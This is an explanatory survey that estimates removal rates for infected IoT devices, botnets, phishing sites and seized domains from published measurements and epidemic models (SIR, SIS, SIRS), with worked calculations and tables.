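Some devices cannot update themselves, and others come from a maker that has stopped supporting them. *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) covers models that D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear had declared end-of-life, meaning that the maker no longer promises to repair flaws. Researchers found 182 of the 294 known flaws in D-Link's end-of-life models only after support had ended. D-Link's DIR-600 router, for example, lost support in December 2010, and researchers found 16 flaws in it between 2013 and 2019.

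D-Link patched some unsupported models, but not consistently. For six flaws that it had fixed in at least one model, Wang and colleagues found 97 combinations of flaw and vulnerable model. D-Link had supplied a working patch for 28 of them and an ineffective one for another 17. In one device, a 2015 version of the firmware (the device's built-in software) reintroduced a flaw that a 2013 version had fixed.

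A device can also be out of date on the day it is made. *One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel* (2022) compared the third-party components in firmware with the newest versions available when the maker released it. On average, the components were more than five years (1,948 days) behind. Software in use can be even older. *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (2022) found three devices running versions of cURL, a common program for transferring data, that were about 12 years old. These three are extreme cases and don't indicate the average age.

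Owners often see no sign that support has ended. In *When Apps Outlive Vendors*, Kang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) collected 61,500 Android apps that appeared to control household devices and had either left Google's app store or gone two years without an update. About a third of a hand-checked sample did not control any device, so the true number is nearer 41,000. The developer of one app for smart plugs and appliances released its last update in April 2020 without announcing that it was the last. The app still works and remains on thousands of phones. Kang and colleagues suggest that some owners are unaware that the maker has abandoned their device, but they did not survey owners.

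### Mirai and Hajime

Mirai originally spread by logging in to cameras, video recorders and routers with unchanged factory passwords, not by exploiting a software flaw. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues used a network telescope of 4.7 million addresses to count the devices scanning at the start of each hour. The outbreak began on 1 August 2016, doubled about every 75 minutes at first and reached 64,500 devices within 20 hours. The population then fluctuated between 200,000 and 300,000, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

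The November peak came from a variant that attacked home routers through a flaw in their remote management. Deutsche Telekom sent its customers' routers an automatic update soon after the attack. Irish and British providers were among the ten most infected networks between 25 and 27 November but had dropped out by 10 December. Antonakakis and colleagues attribute this drop to prompt patching. Most of the remaining infections were in South America and Southeast Asia, as they had been before the new variant.

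Between 21 September and 28 February the number of infections fell from about 330,000 to 107,000, a net decline of 0.049 per week, with a mean lifetime of 20 weeks. Retirement can't explain a fall of two thirds, because if devices last five years on average, only about 8% would have gone out of use in that time. Infections in Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%, or 0.18 per week (a mean lifetime of 5.4 weeks), and Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that some network operators intervened. But even without the three networks that improved most, the decline was about 0.04 per week, and its cause is unknown. Some devices may have been taken over by rival malware, and most were probably still in use with the same passwords.

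Herwig and colleagues found a steady population of about 40,000 Hajime bots from January 2018 until late March, when the operator added a new method of infection. The number passed 93,000 within two days. Another new method pushed it to 95,746 in May, but it fell back to about 42,000 by the end of that month. The net decline was roughly 0.26 per week, equivalent to a mean lifetime of less than four weeks. Device retirement is again much too slow to explain this decline.

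Individual Hajime bots seemed to disappear even faster. Their median lifetime was 5.6 hours during ten quiet days in March. If the hazard was constant, this corresponds to a mean lifetime of eight hours and a removal rate of 21 per week. However, this measures how long a bot's identifying key lasts, and a device gets a new key if it restarts and is reinfected. Herwig and colleagues suspected that restarts explained most of the turnover but could not confirm it. If they were right, 21 per week is several thousand times the rate of lasting removal.

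### From device lifetimes to a removal rate

Infection counts change for many reasons other than retirement, so the retirement rate has to be estimated from device lifetimes. If the time from a device's first use to its retirement averages five years (261 weeks) and the hazard of retirement is constant, the retirement rate is 1/261, or 0.0038, per week.

A constant hazard is unrealistic here, since an old router is more likely than a new one to go out of use next week. If every device instead lasted exactly five years, a device infected at a random age would have 2.5 years left on average. The effective removal rate would then be 0.0077 per week, twice the rate under a constant hazard.

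Most real cases lie between these two, and a general formula covers them all. Assume that sales and retirements have been in balance for a long time. A device that lasts eight years is then four times as likely to be in use on a given day as one that lasts two, so malware that infects devices at random reaches long-lived devices more often. The chance of infecting a device with lifetime L is proportional to L, and such a device has L/2 left on average. The mean remaining life is therefore

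E[L × L/2] / E[L] = E[L²] / (2E[L])

where E denotes the average over all devices sold. The same quantity can be written as (E[L]/2)(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of L divided by its mean. When all lifetimes are equal, c is 0 and the remaining life is half the mean. With a constant hazard, c is 1 and the remaining life equals the mean.

| Lifetimes of devices | Mean life | Mean remaining life when infected | Effective removal rate per week |
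|---|---|---|---|
| All exactly 5 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | 0.0077 |
| Half last 2 years, half last 8 | 5 years | 3.4 years | 0.0056 |
| Constant hazard | 5 years | 5 years | 0.0038 |
| 90% last 3 years, 10% last 23 | 5 years | 6.1 years | 0.0031 |
| All exactly 10 years | 10 years | 5 years | 0.0038 |
| Constant hazard | 10 years | 10 years | 0.0019 |

In the fourth row, an infected device has more time left on average than a new device does, because the 10% of devices that last 23 years make up 46% of the devices in use.

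In each of the first four rows, one device in 261 goes out of use each week as long as sales continue, so counting discarded devices would not reveal which row is correct. Five years after sales stop, no devices are left if each lasts exactly five years, but 37% are left if the hazard is constant. R0 depends on the mean remaining life.

There are few measurements of L. Kang and colleagues cite a finding that users expect such devices to stay in use for about a decade, which would put the removal rate between 0.0019 and 0.0038 per week, depending on how much lifetimes vary. But people may not keep their devices as long as they expect to.

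### Unsupported devices that stay online

Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on device lifetimes. Between June 2020 and May 2021, they made 39 weekly searches for end-of-life models with ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The last search found 2,166,088 devices, nearly all of them routers and cameras. Of these, 293,478 were models that had lost support more than five years earlier.

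These figures allow a rough estimate of the retirement rate. TP-Link gave no end-of-support dates and Netgear had few active devices, so nearly all of the 293,478 old devices must have been D-Link's, out of about 1.27 million D-Link devices. Suppose that the same number of devices lost support each year, that nobody bought one afterwards, and that devices were retired at a constant rate γ per year. The share more than five years past the end of support would then be e^(−5γ). A share of 23% gives a γ of 0.29 per year, or 0.0056 per week, and a mean lifetime of 3.4 years after support ends. Excluding the DSL-2640B, a single model that accounts for 125,907 of the old devices, gives a rate of 0.0074 per week and a mean of 2.6 years.

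Wang and colleagues found 40 of D-Link's end-of-life models still on sale on Amazon, so the assumption that sales ended with support is wrong. They suggest these sales as one reason the total number of devices stayed stable. If devices lasted five years on average, about 8,300 of the 2.17 million would go out of use each week. Without new sales, the total would then have fallen by about 10% over the last 26 weeks of the study, when the list of models no longer changed.

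If V is the number of vulnerable devices in use, b the number sold per week and γ the retirement rate, then

dV/dt = b − γV

and V settles at b/γ. At that level sales offset retirement entirely, however short-lived the individual devices are.

The stable total is weak evidence that this was happening, because ZoomEye's records are often out of date. When Wang and colleagues tested ten models, ZoomEye listed 39,274 devices, but their sample checks implied that only about 17,000 were really there. The weekly searches discarded addresses that gave no reply but apparently did not recheck which model was replying. If a customer replaced an old D-Link router with one from another maker, the address could have stayed in the count.

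Continued sales also change the course of an outbreak. In the SIR model, an infection eventually runs out of vulnerable hosts. But if each owner who retires an infected router buys an identical one, replacement has the same effect in the equations as cleaning the old router and leaving it vulnerable. The SIR model becomes an SIS model, and the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R0 if R0 is above 1. With an R0 of 4, the infected share would stay at three quarters indefinitely, even though every infected device is eventually replaced.

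### TV boxes infected before sale

Some Android TV boxes are sold with malware already installed. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million such boxes, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Google concluded that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the malware itself. The malware made the boxes available to residential proxy services, which rent out household internet connections to customers who want to hide where their traffic comes from.

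A box infected before sale is infected for its whole life, so the mean infectious lifetime is the mean life of a box, E[L], rather than its mean remaining life. With a mean life of five years, the removal rate is 0.0038 per week, even if all boxes last equally long. If shops sell infected boxes at a rate of *a* per week, the number in use settles at *a* × E[L], even if the malware doesn't spread (R0 = 0). With a five-year mean life, sales of about 5,000 infected boxes per week would maintain a botnet of 1.3 million.

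Such sales are plausible for products in ordinary shops. Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025) describes the Superbox, a streaming device that requires software that relays strangers' internet traffic. Retailers like Best Buy and Walmart sold it for around $400. Another brand, MECOOL, whose devices contained Videostrong's malware, became much more popular after a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers endorsed it in 2023.

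Proxy software also let other criminals infect devices. Krebs on Security's *Who Benefited from the Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets?* (2026) reports that Kimwolf, a successor to the Aisuru botnet, targeted proxy software that came installed on more than a thousand models of TV box. Kimwolf infected over two million devices, but Synthient, a company that tracks proxy services, saw about 12 million Kimwolf addresses per week, according to The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices* (2026). Counting addresses would therefore have given about six times the actual number of devices.

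Defenders fought Kimwolf mostly without touching the boxes. After Synthient published its research, dozens of proxy providers closed the route that Kimwolf had used to spread, and the botnet split into much smaller pieces. In the model, this lowered β and left the retirement rate unchanged. The authorities seized Kimwolf's servers in March 2026 and an arrest followed in May, but *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reports that a new version had been running since February.

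The action against XCPE likewise took away the domains and servers that controlled the boxes, but not the boxes themselves. If sales of infected boxes stopped, half of those in use would remain after 2.5 years, assuming every box lasts exactly five years. With a constant hazard and a mean life of five years, it would take 3.5 years to reach half. Google says it has also fixed the weakness that let Videostrong load its malware when a customer first switched on a box. That should reduce the number of new infected boxes, unless manufacturers find another way to install malware.

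### Replacement orders and support periods

An order to replace unsupported devices directly raises the retirement rate. CISA issued one, Binding Operational Directive 26-02, on 5 February 2026, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases BOD 26-02* (2026). It covers edge devices such as routers and firewalls. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, federal agencies have three months to inventory the devices on CISA's list, a year to replace those already past the end of support and 18 months to deal with all the devices they have identified.

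If agencies replace devices at an even pace over the year, a device stays in use for another 26 weeks on average, which gives a removal rate of 0.038 per week. This is ten times the rate for a five-year life with a constant hazard. If agencies replace every device on the last day, the rate is 0.019. Missing one device in ten also nearly halves the rate. Suppose agencies replace 90% of the devices evenly over the year and keep the other 10% for five more years on average. The mean remaining life is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95 years, which gives a rate of 0.020 per week.

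The directive binds only federal civilian agencies (HSToday, *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security*). It does not apply to households, and most of the devices in Mirai, Hajime and Kimwolf were consumer products.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require makers of most connected products, including consumer products, to handle flaws for at least five years, or for the expected time of use if that is shorter. Such a rule reduces the number of devices that get no patches, although it doesn't make anybody retire a device sooner. If every device lasts ten years, 80% of the devices in use are unsupported when makers support each one for two years, and 50% when they support it for five. If owners installed every patch, a worm that exploited a patched flaw would need an R0 above 1.25 to grow with two years of support, and above 2 with five.

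The benefit would arrive slowly if the rule covered only devices sold after it took effect. In this example, nothing would change for the first two years, because old devices would lose support at the same rate as before and new ones would have had support anyway. The unsupported share would then fall steadily, reaching 50% five years after the rule began. A support period would also not help with boxes like Videostrong's, because the maker responsible for the updates is the one who installed the malware.

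## How fast phishing sites and malicious servers are taken down

A malicious website has a name that a registrar sold and often sits on a hosting company's server. Either company can disable the site in minutes once it decides to. An infected TV box, by contrast, can stay in a living room for years because usually only its owner can get rid of it. Removal rates for malicious sites are therefore often several per week, compared with 0.009 to about 0.03 per week for Conficker.

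Most of the measurements concern phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to collect visitors' passwords. Criminals set up each site and email the link to potential victims. Because phishing sites do not copy themselves, only the removal part of an epidemic model applies directly, with the site as the host and γ as the rate at which sites go offline.

### From going live to going offline

After a site goes live, somebody has to notice it, confirm that it is fraudulent and work out who can disable it. That may be the hosting company, the internet provider of a hijacked machine or the domain's registrar. A report then has to reach that company, and an employee has to act on it.

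These steps follow one another, so their average durations add up:

1/γ = detection time + reporting time + response time

The steps of a takedown happen one after another, so their delays add, whereas cleanup and retirement act on a host at the same time, so their rates add. The slowest step of a takedown therefore has the most effect on the removal rate. If detection takes 30 hours on average, reporting takes six and the provider's response takes four, the site is online for an average of 40 hours and the removal rate is 4.2 per week. Using only the provider's response time would give a rate of 42 per week. Halving that response time would raise the true rate only to 4.4.

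*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) describes two small experiments that tested how internet providers respond to takedown requests. In 2004, Dutch researchers posted an out-of-copyright text with ten providers, then sent false copyright complaints. Seven providers removed the text, after between three hours and three days. Some had lost the first complaint and acted only after a reminder. In the other experiment, in 2003, a British provider removed a similar text, but an American one insisted on a declaration under penalty of perjury, which the researchers would not give.

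The wording of a report can determine whether anyone acts on it, but the evidence comes from false complaints to a dozen providers, which is weak evidence for phishing. Around 2003, when phishing was new, complaining about a copied logo often worked better than complaining about the fraud.

### Ordinary phishing sites in 2007

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, collected eight weeks of reports from PhishTank, where volunteers submit and check suspected phishing links. Their software visited each site twice an hour until the site disappeared or its content changed. If a site failed to answer, the software kept trying for at least 48 hours. After merging duplicates and setting aside two unusual types of site, they had lifetimes for 1,695 ordinary phishing sites.

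The phishing sites had a mean lifetime of 61.7 hours and a median of 19.5 hours. With 168 hours in a week, the mean gives a removal rate of 168/61.7, or 2.7 per week. Treating the median as a half-life gives 0.693 × 168/19.5, or 6.0 per week, which implies a mean lifetime of 28 hours. The second rate is 2.2 times the first, although both come from the same sites.

The rates differ because the hazard fell quickly. Of the 1,695 sites, 57% were gone within 24 hours and 28% lasted more than two days, so the removal rate fell from 5.9 per week on the first day to 3.0 per week on the second. One site lasted over 17 weeks.

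A lognormal distribution fitted the lifetimes well, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. With lifetimes in hours, the logarithms had a mean μ of 3.01 and a standard deviation σ of 1.47. The formulas for this distribution give

median = e^μ = 20 hours

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 60 hours

On the fitted curve, the removal rate falls to 1.3 per week for sites that have survived one week and 0.46 per week for those that have survived four. Moore and Clayton suggest that the curve has this shape because removal depends on several independent conditions, such as whether anyone detects the site and whether the provider has dealt with phishing before. The fit doesn't prove this, since a mixture of fast and slow providers could produce a similar curve.

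The researchers measured each site's lifetime from when PhishTank received a report, which lowers the mean by omitting any earlier time online. They also excluded sites that had gone before their first visit, which raises the mean by removing the shortest lifetimes. About half of the phishing sites on Yahoo's free webspace had disappeared before PhishTank listed them. The other 174 lasted 23.8 hours on average, a removal rate of 7.1 per week. Counting an equal number with a lifetime of zero would double the rate to 14 per week.

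The Russian free host by.ru took longer, with a mean of 53 hours, or a removal rate of 3.2 per week. Removal also became faster with experience. Phishing sites first appeared on the Italian free host alice.it in April 2007, and the company removed none of them until early May, but it acted much faster after that. Similarly, when one phishing gang began using .hk and .cn domains, they lasted much longer in the first month than later on. A rate measured at experienced providers would be too high for a provider new to the problem.

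### Sites that the takedown firm never hears about

Banks usually hire specialist firms to get phishing sites removed. These firms claimed to do it within hours, but Moore and Clayton measured removal times of days. They attributed the difference to each firm keeping its own list of sites and not sharing it with competitors, so a firm could not report sites that only its competitors knew about.

*An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compared the lists of two takedown firms with other sources for the last three months of 2007. One firm never learned of 2,219 sites that were attacking its clients. These sites lasted 112 hours on average, a removal rate of 1.5 per week. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the research, reports that across both firms' clients, a site lasted about five days longer if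 the responsible firm never learned of it, and two days longer if the firm learned of it late.

The data on incentives separate the effects of detection and response even more clearly. In January 2008, Moore and Clayton found 395 phishing sites on free webspace that imitated two brands of the same e-commerce company. The 240 sites on the company's list lasted 4.3 hours on average, a removal rate of 39 per week. The 155 it had missed lasted 115 hours on average, a rate of 1.5 per week. The difference was nearly the same for sites on hijacked machines, which lasted 3.5 hours if the company had listed them and 104 hours if it had missed them.

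The missed sites on free webspace made up 39% of the total but 95% of the hours online. If the company had taken half as long to remove the sites it knew about, the overall mean would have dropped only from 47.6 to 46.3 hours. If it had known about all the sites and removed them at its usual speed, the mean would have been 4.3 hours. The 4.3-hour figure is a best case, because some of the missed sites may have been harder to remove for other reasons.

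The median lifetime of all 395 sites was zero, because most had gone before the researchers' software could visit them. Converting this median to a rate would give an infinite γ.

In Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, Moore estimates that sites unknown to the firm responsible for removing them account for more than half of the total time phishing sites spend online. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* describes a proposal by Moore and Clayton that firms exchange their unverified lists of sites. Eric Olson, a vice president at the security company Cyveillance, objected that the best firms would stop investing in detection if weaker competitors got the results for free. If so, sharing would slow removal in the long run. The measured lifetimes cannot show whether he is right, because they come from a period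 when firms did not share.

### When the victims arrive

A phishing site does harm only while people visit it, and the visits may end before the site goes offline. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured the visits directly. Many phishing pages load images or other files from the servers of the company they imitate, which lets that company see when someone opens the page. Working with a large financial services company, the researchers recorded 4.8 million victims in the year from October 2018.

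On average, 21 hours passed between the first and last victims' visits to a phishing site. Anti-phishing organisations detected an attack nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect. If a site counts as removed once its last victim has left, the removal rate is 8.0 per week.

This rate is not directly comparable with the 2.7 per week for site lifetimes, because visits can stop while the site stays up, once the criminals have sent all their emails or browsers warn people away. The end of visits may still be the better measure for a model of spread, since a site without visitors causes no new harm. A model that uses the longer site lifetime would have to lower the transmission rate as the site ages.

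About 38% of the victims' visits came after detection, so removing every site as soon as it was detected would have prevented only those visits. Preventing the other 62% would have required earlier detection.

The method covers only phishing pages that load files from the real company, which made up 39% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at it. The 21-hour average describes a typical attack rather than what a typical victim encountered, because the largest 10% of attacks drew 89% of the victims. Some campaigns stayed online for up to nine months.

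### How motivation affects removal

Moore and Clayton also compared phishing with other types of illegal site. Some of these sites used fast-flux, in which a domain name points to a constantly changing set of hijacked machines. Removing one machine then achieves little, so defenders have to get the registrar to suspend the domain.

| Type of site and period | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime | Rate per week from the mean | Rate per week from the median |
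|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing, early 2007 | 62 hours | 20 hours | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| Phishing on fast-flux domains, January 2008 | 96 hours | 26 hours | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Fake escrow agents, late 2007 | 222 hours | 25 hours | 0.76 | 4.8 |
| Recruitment of money launderers, 2007–2008 | 308 hours | 188 hours | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Child sexual abuse images, 2007 | 719 hours | 288 hours | 0.23 | 0.40 |
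| Pharmacies on fast-flux domains, late 2007 | 1,371 hours | 1,405 hours | 0.12 | 0.083 |

The removal rates in the last column are calculated by treating the median lifetime as a half-life. This overstates the rate by a factor of six for fake escrow agents, which pretend to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. It understates the rate for the pharmacies, because their lifetimes were not skewed towards long-lived sites.

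Online pharmacies that used fast-flux hosting lasted 14 times as long as phishing sites that used it. Moore and Clayton concluded that the motivation of the people seeking removal matters far more than the criminals' technology. Banks pay to have phishing sites removed, but apparently almost nobody was trying to remove the pharmacies.

Banks also did little about sites that recruited people to launder the proceeds of phishing. These sites harmed all banks together, so no single bank had enough reason to act, and banks left removal to volunteers. Volunteers also handled fake escrow sites, and half of the escrow sites they knew of disappeared within about a day.

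Child sexual abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, yet the sites hosting them stayed up for a month on average. Moore and Clayton attribute the delay to how reports were passed on. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, contacted British providers directly and expected removal within 48 hours. For sites abroad, it sent reports to the police or a hotline in that country, and these did not always forward them quickly. Firms working for banks wrote directly to the provider, whatever country it was in.

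In a Zscaler company blog post, *The Best Offense against Malicious Sites is Good Defense*, Louie (2019) reports that a volunteer initiative by the Swiss project abuse.ch took down more than 100,000 malware distribution sites in ten months. That is about 2,300 per week, but the removal rate γ also depends on how many sites were online. If 2,300 were online at a time, γ would be 1.0 per week and a site would last a week on average. If 10,000 were online, γ would be 0.23 per week and the average lifetime would be more than four weeks.

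### Hosts that ignore reports

A few uncooperative hosts can dominate the mean lifetime of sites while barely affecting the median. Suppose 95% of sites are with hosts that remove them after one day on average, and 5% are with hosts that ignore reports. If sites at the hosts that ignore reports last about 57 days, as the pharmacies did, the overall mean lifetime rises from one day to 3.8 days, and the removal rate falls from 7 per week to 1.8. Assuming a constant hazard at each type of host, the median rises only from 16.6 hours to about 18 hours.

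The share of sites at uncooperative hosts isn't fixed, because criminals choose where to put their sites. If it rose from 5% to 20%, the mean lifetime would be 12 days and the rate 0.57 per week, even if cooperative hosts worked as fast as before. Features other than a lack of cooperation can also attract criminals. *Criminal Use of Domain Names* (Cybercrime Information Center, 2019) notes that several registrars that had appeared at least once on a list of the most abused all offered bulk registration and attractive prices.

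Long-lived sites also build up over time. Of 96 phishing sites online on 1 October 2007, Moore and Clayton found 12 still online after four weeks and ten after six. The removal rate was 0.52 per week over the first four weeks and 0.09 over the next two, though only two sites disappeared then. Both rates are far below the 2.7 per week for newly reported sites, because a count on a single day includes many sites that earlier takedowns missed.

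If a host refuses to act, other network operators can stop carrying its traffic. *Dead Phish*, a study of deactivated phishing sites, lists Atrivo, McColo and Pricewert as providers cut off this way. Hardly any of such a provider's sites are removed for a long period, and then all of them go offline at once. A model with a constant removal rate γ cannot reproduce this pattern.

### Sites that reappear at a new address

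After a takedown, criminals often put the same fake pages on another server. In the epidemic models, the old site counts as removed and the new one as a new infection. Someone usually has to report the new site separately, to a different company.

The number of phishing sites online settles at b/γ, as the number of vulnerable devices does, where b is now the number of sites that criminals set up per week. To keep 20 ordinary phishing sites online at the 2007 removal rate, a gang would have to set up about 54 per week. If defenders removed sites twice as fast, the gang would have to set up about 109.

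Treating each reappearance as a failed removal would measure the lifetime of the whole campaign. Ten consecutive sites, each online for 62 hours, would look like one site with a lifetime of 26 days and a removal rate of 0.27 per week instead of 2.7. A model that used this lower rate and also counted each new site as an infection would count the replacements twice.

The formula treats b and γ as independent, but a gang can speed up its replacements when removal speeds up. Moore and Clayton saw this in the "rock-phish" gang, which they treated separately from ordinary phishing. The gang accounted for about half of all PhishTank reports in early 2007. Its domains pointed to a pool of hijacked machines and switched to another machine when one was lost. The number of machines added each day tracked the number removed, with a correlation of 0.74, and Moore and Clayton suspect that the gang had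 automated the replacement. For domains, which cost money, the correlation was only 0.34.

With automatic replacement, faster removal doesn't reduce the number of sites until the gang runs short of machines or money. At least two of the gang's machines were working at almost all times during the eight weeks, although each machine lasted about a week on average (a removal rate of 0.98 per week) and each domain 95 hours (1.8 per week). A modeller has to decide whether to count the machine or the domain as the host, because removing one machine did not take the site offline. Internet providers removed machines and registrars suspended domains with almost no coordination, as the correlation between their daily removals was 0.14.

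### Domains that return to the market

Suspending a domain doesn't always remove it permanently. *Cracking the Wall of Confinement*, by Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues, used six years of domain name system records to trace more than 620,000 domains that authorities or companies had taken down. To take down a domain, the party seeking its removal sends a complaint to the registrar or obtains a court order. The registrar, or the registry that manages the domain ending, then points the domain to a sinkhole or deactivates it.

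Domains stayed out of use for two years on average, but more than 14% of those taken down in the latest ten months were already back on the market. If the takedowns were spread evenly over that period, they happened about five months earlier on average, which gives a release rate of roughly 0.7% of seized domains per week.

Most buyers of released domains may be harmless, so this is an upper limit on the rate at which criminals get them back. Criminals do recover some domains. For example, the original attacker bought back ugnazi.com in 2017, five years after its takedown. Defenders can also lose domains by accident. In 2011, the Conficker Working Group let three domains that its sinkholes depended on expire, and the buyers gained control of the traffic to more than 30,000 seized domains.

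## Reinfection after cleanup

A criminal can recover a seized domain, and a cleaned computer can catch the same malware again. Reinfection usually has one of four causes. The owner may have removed the malware without fixing the flaw that let it in or changing the password the attacker guessed. A hidden copy of the malware, or a backdoor the attacker left, may have survived the cleanup. Another infected computer may also pass the malware back by a different route, such as a shared folder or a USB stick.

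Two populations with the same transmission and removal rates can end up with very different numbers of infected hosts if cleanup protects hosts from reinfection in one population but not in the other.

### Lasting infection in three models

In the SIS model, every host is either infected or vulnerable, so s = 1 − i and

di/dt = β(1 − i)i − γi

The infected share stops changing when β(1 − i) = γ. If β is larger than γ, infection settles at

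i = 1 − γ/β

In the SIR model, the infected share eventually falls to zero unless new vulnerable hosts arrive, because the removed share grows at the rate γi as long as any host is infected, and it can't exceed 100%.

The SIRS model lies between the two, because hosts gain protection and later lose it. An owner might reset a router and bring back the factory password, or install an update that reintroduces an old flaw, as one D-Link update did. If protected hosts become vulnerable again at a rate δ, the equations are

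ds/dt = −βsi + δr

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi − δr

When the shares are constant, the second equation gives s = γ/β and the third gives r = γi/δ. The three shares add up to 1, so i(1 + γ/δ) = 1 − γ/β, and

i = (1 − γ/β) × δ/(δ + γ)

Suppose β is 0.5 per week and γ is 0.25, so that an infection lasts four weeks on average and R0 is 2.

| Model | Rate of losing protection (δ) per week | Mean duration of protection | Lasting infected share |
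|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | – | none | 50% |
| SIRS | 0.25 | 4 weeks | 25% |
| SIRS | 0.05 | 20 weeks | 8.3% |
| SIRS | 0.005 | 200 weeks | 1.0% |
| SIR | 0 | permanent | 0% |

With a δ of 0.005, an average host spends 204 weeks vulnerable, four weeks infected and 200 weeks protected before the cycle starts again, so it is infected about 1% of the time. In the SIS model it alternates between four weeks vulnerable and four weeks infected.

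The early outbreak looks the same in every row of the table because hardly any host has been cleaned yet. Infections grow at 0.25 per week and double about every three weeks. A modeller with only the first few months of data therefore needs another source to learn whether, and how soon, cleaned hosts can be reinfected. Later, infections in the SIS model keep rising towards 50%, while in the SIR model they peak at about 15% and then fall towards zero. With a δ of 0.005, the SIRS model follows the SIR curve at first, then approaches 1% in ever smaller waves about three and a half years apart. In a small population, the infection could die out by chance between waves.

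### Failed cleanups and partial protection

The cause of a reinfection determines which term of the model it belongs to. If a hidden copy survives and soon starts spreading again, the cleanup did not remove the host. When a share f of cleanups fails this way, the true removal rate is (1 − f)γ. If f is 20%, R0 in the example rises from 2 to 2.5.

If the cleanup removes the malware completely but leaves the flaw, some other host has to infect the machine again. The transmission rate already includes that infection, so R0 stays at 2. Lowering γ as well would count the same event twice. But the lasting share does change. If a share p of cleaned hosts is vulnerable again at once and the rest gain temporary protection, infection settles at

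i = (1 − γ/β) × δ/(δ + (1 − p)γ)

With a δ of 0.005, the lasting infected share is 1.9% when half of all cleanups leave the flaw in place, and 8.3% when nine in ten do. Infection stays far below the SIS model's 50% even when most cleanups leave the flaw, as long as some owners repair it.

*Know Your Enemy* (Leder and Werner, 2009) reports that Conficker, while running, blocked other malware from entering through the Windows flaw it had used. Removing the worm from an unpatched computer presumably removed that block too, which may explain the reinfections some organisations reported after restarting disinfected machines. Nobody recorded how often this happened, but these cases fit the SIS model.

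Patching gave only partial protection because Conficker had other routes of infection. If a patch stops a share e of transmissions, the reproduction number among patched computers is (1 − e)R0. With invented values of 2 for R0 and 40% for e, this number is 1.2, and Conficker would persist on 17% of the computers even if every owner had installed the patch and cleaned the machine promptly.

Leder and Werner responded to the reinfections with a "vaccination" tool. Each copy of Conficker left a marker in the computer's memory so that later copies could detect that the worm was already running. The tool created the markers of versions A, B and C on clean computers, which kept those versions from installing themselves. A cleaned computer thus became immune, as in the SIR model, without a patch. A new version with a different marker could have ended that immunity for every vaccinated computer on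 the same day, and a constant δ does not describe such a sudden change well.

### Hijacked websites

The largest set of reinfection measurements comes from *Remedying Web Hijacking*, by Li, Ho and colleagues, which analysed 760,935 hijackings of legitimate websites that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. Google's Safe Browsing system looked for sites that infected visitors' computers, and its Search Quality system looked for sites that attackers were using for scams or to manipulate search results. Owners cleaned 41% of the sites within a month, which corresponds to a removal rate of 0.12 per week and a mean lifetime of eight weeks.

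Within 30 days of a successful cleanup, Google again flagged 22.3% of the Search Quality sites and 6.0% of the Safe Browsing sites. Li and colleagues name backdoors, unchanged passwords and outdated software as the likely reasons. They could not see which of these applied to each site, so their data don't show how many cases were failed cleanups and how many were new break-ins.

Among the Search Quality sites that attackers hijacked again, over 20% were back on Google's list within a day and 85% within 15 days. For all cleaned Search Quality sites, that means a reinfection rate of about 0.32 per week on the first day, an average of 0.098 per week over the first 15 days and 0.020 per week over the next 15. The decline suggests that a minority of owners left an obvious way in while most did something that helped, a difference that a model with a single rate δ for all sites would leave out.

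Recently cleaned sites were also much more likely to be hijacked than ordinary websites. Search Quality detected a median of 8,987 hijacked sites per week. If all websites were hijacked at the cleaned sites' rate of 0.059 per week, there would be only about 150,000 websites, but Search Quality flagged 266,742 different ones during the study alone.

The length of the first infection had almost no correlation with reinfection (0.07), so hasty cleanup doesn't seem to explain the repeat cases. Of the sites with several incidents, 53% took longer to clean each time, typically by about ten days, and 36% became quicker, typically by five. The later incidents may have been harder to fix, but a model that gives first and repeat infections the same γ may slightly overestimate how quickly repeat infections are removed.

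Moore and Clayton spent longer following computers that had hosted phishing pages. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evil Searching* reports that about 10% of these machines were compromised again within four weeks and 20% within six months. In 83% of the repeat cases the new page was in a different directory, which suggests that a different attacker had broken in by another route. Such a case counts as a reinfection in a model of vulnerable hosts in general, but not in a model of one particular piece of malware.

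The researchers also had visitor statistics for some of the machines, and 204 of these had a visitor who arrived through a web search for software with known flaws or for traces of an earlier break-in. Attackers broke into 20% of these 204 machines again within four weeks and nearly half within six months. A machine that one attacker finds through a search engine can be found by others in the same way. Machines with publicly readable statistics may also have been less secure to begin with.

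| Cleaned hosts and period | Reinfected during the period | Rate per week | Mean time to reinfection at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Quality sites, first 30 days (Li and colleagues) | 22% | 0.059 | 17 weeks |
| Safe Browsing sites, first 30 days (Li and colleagues) | 6% | 0.014 | 69 weeks |
| Phishing hosts, first 4 weeks (Light Blue Touchpaper) | 10% | 0.026 | 38 weeks |
| Phishing hosts, weeks 4–26 (Light Blue Touchpaper) | 11% | 0.0054 | 3.6 years |
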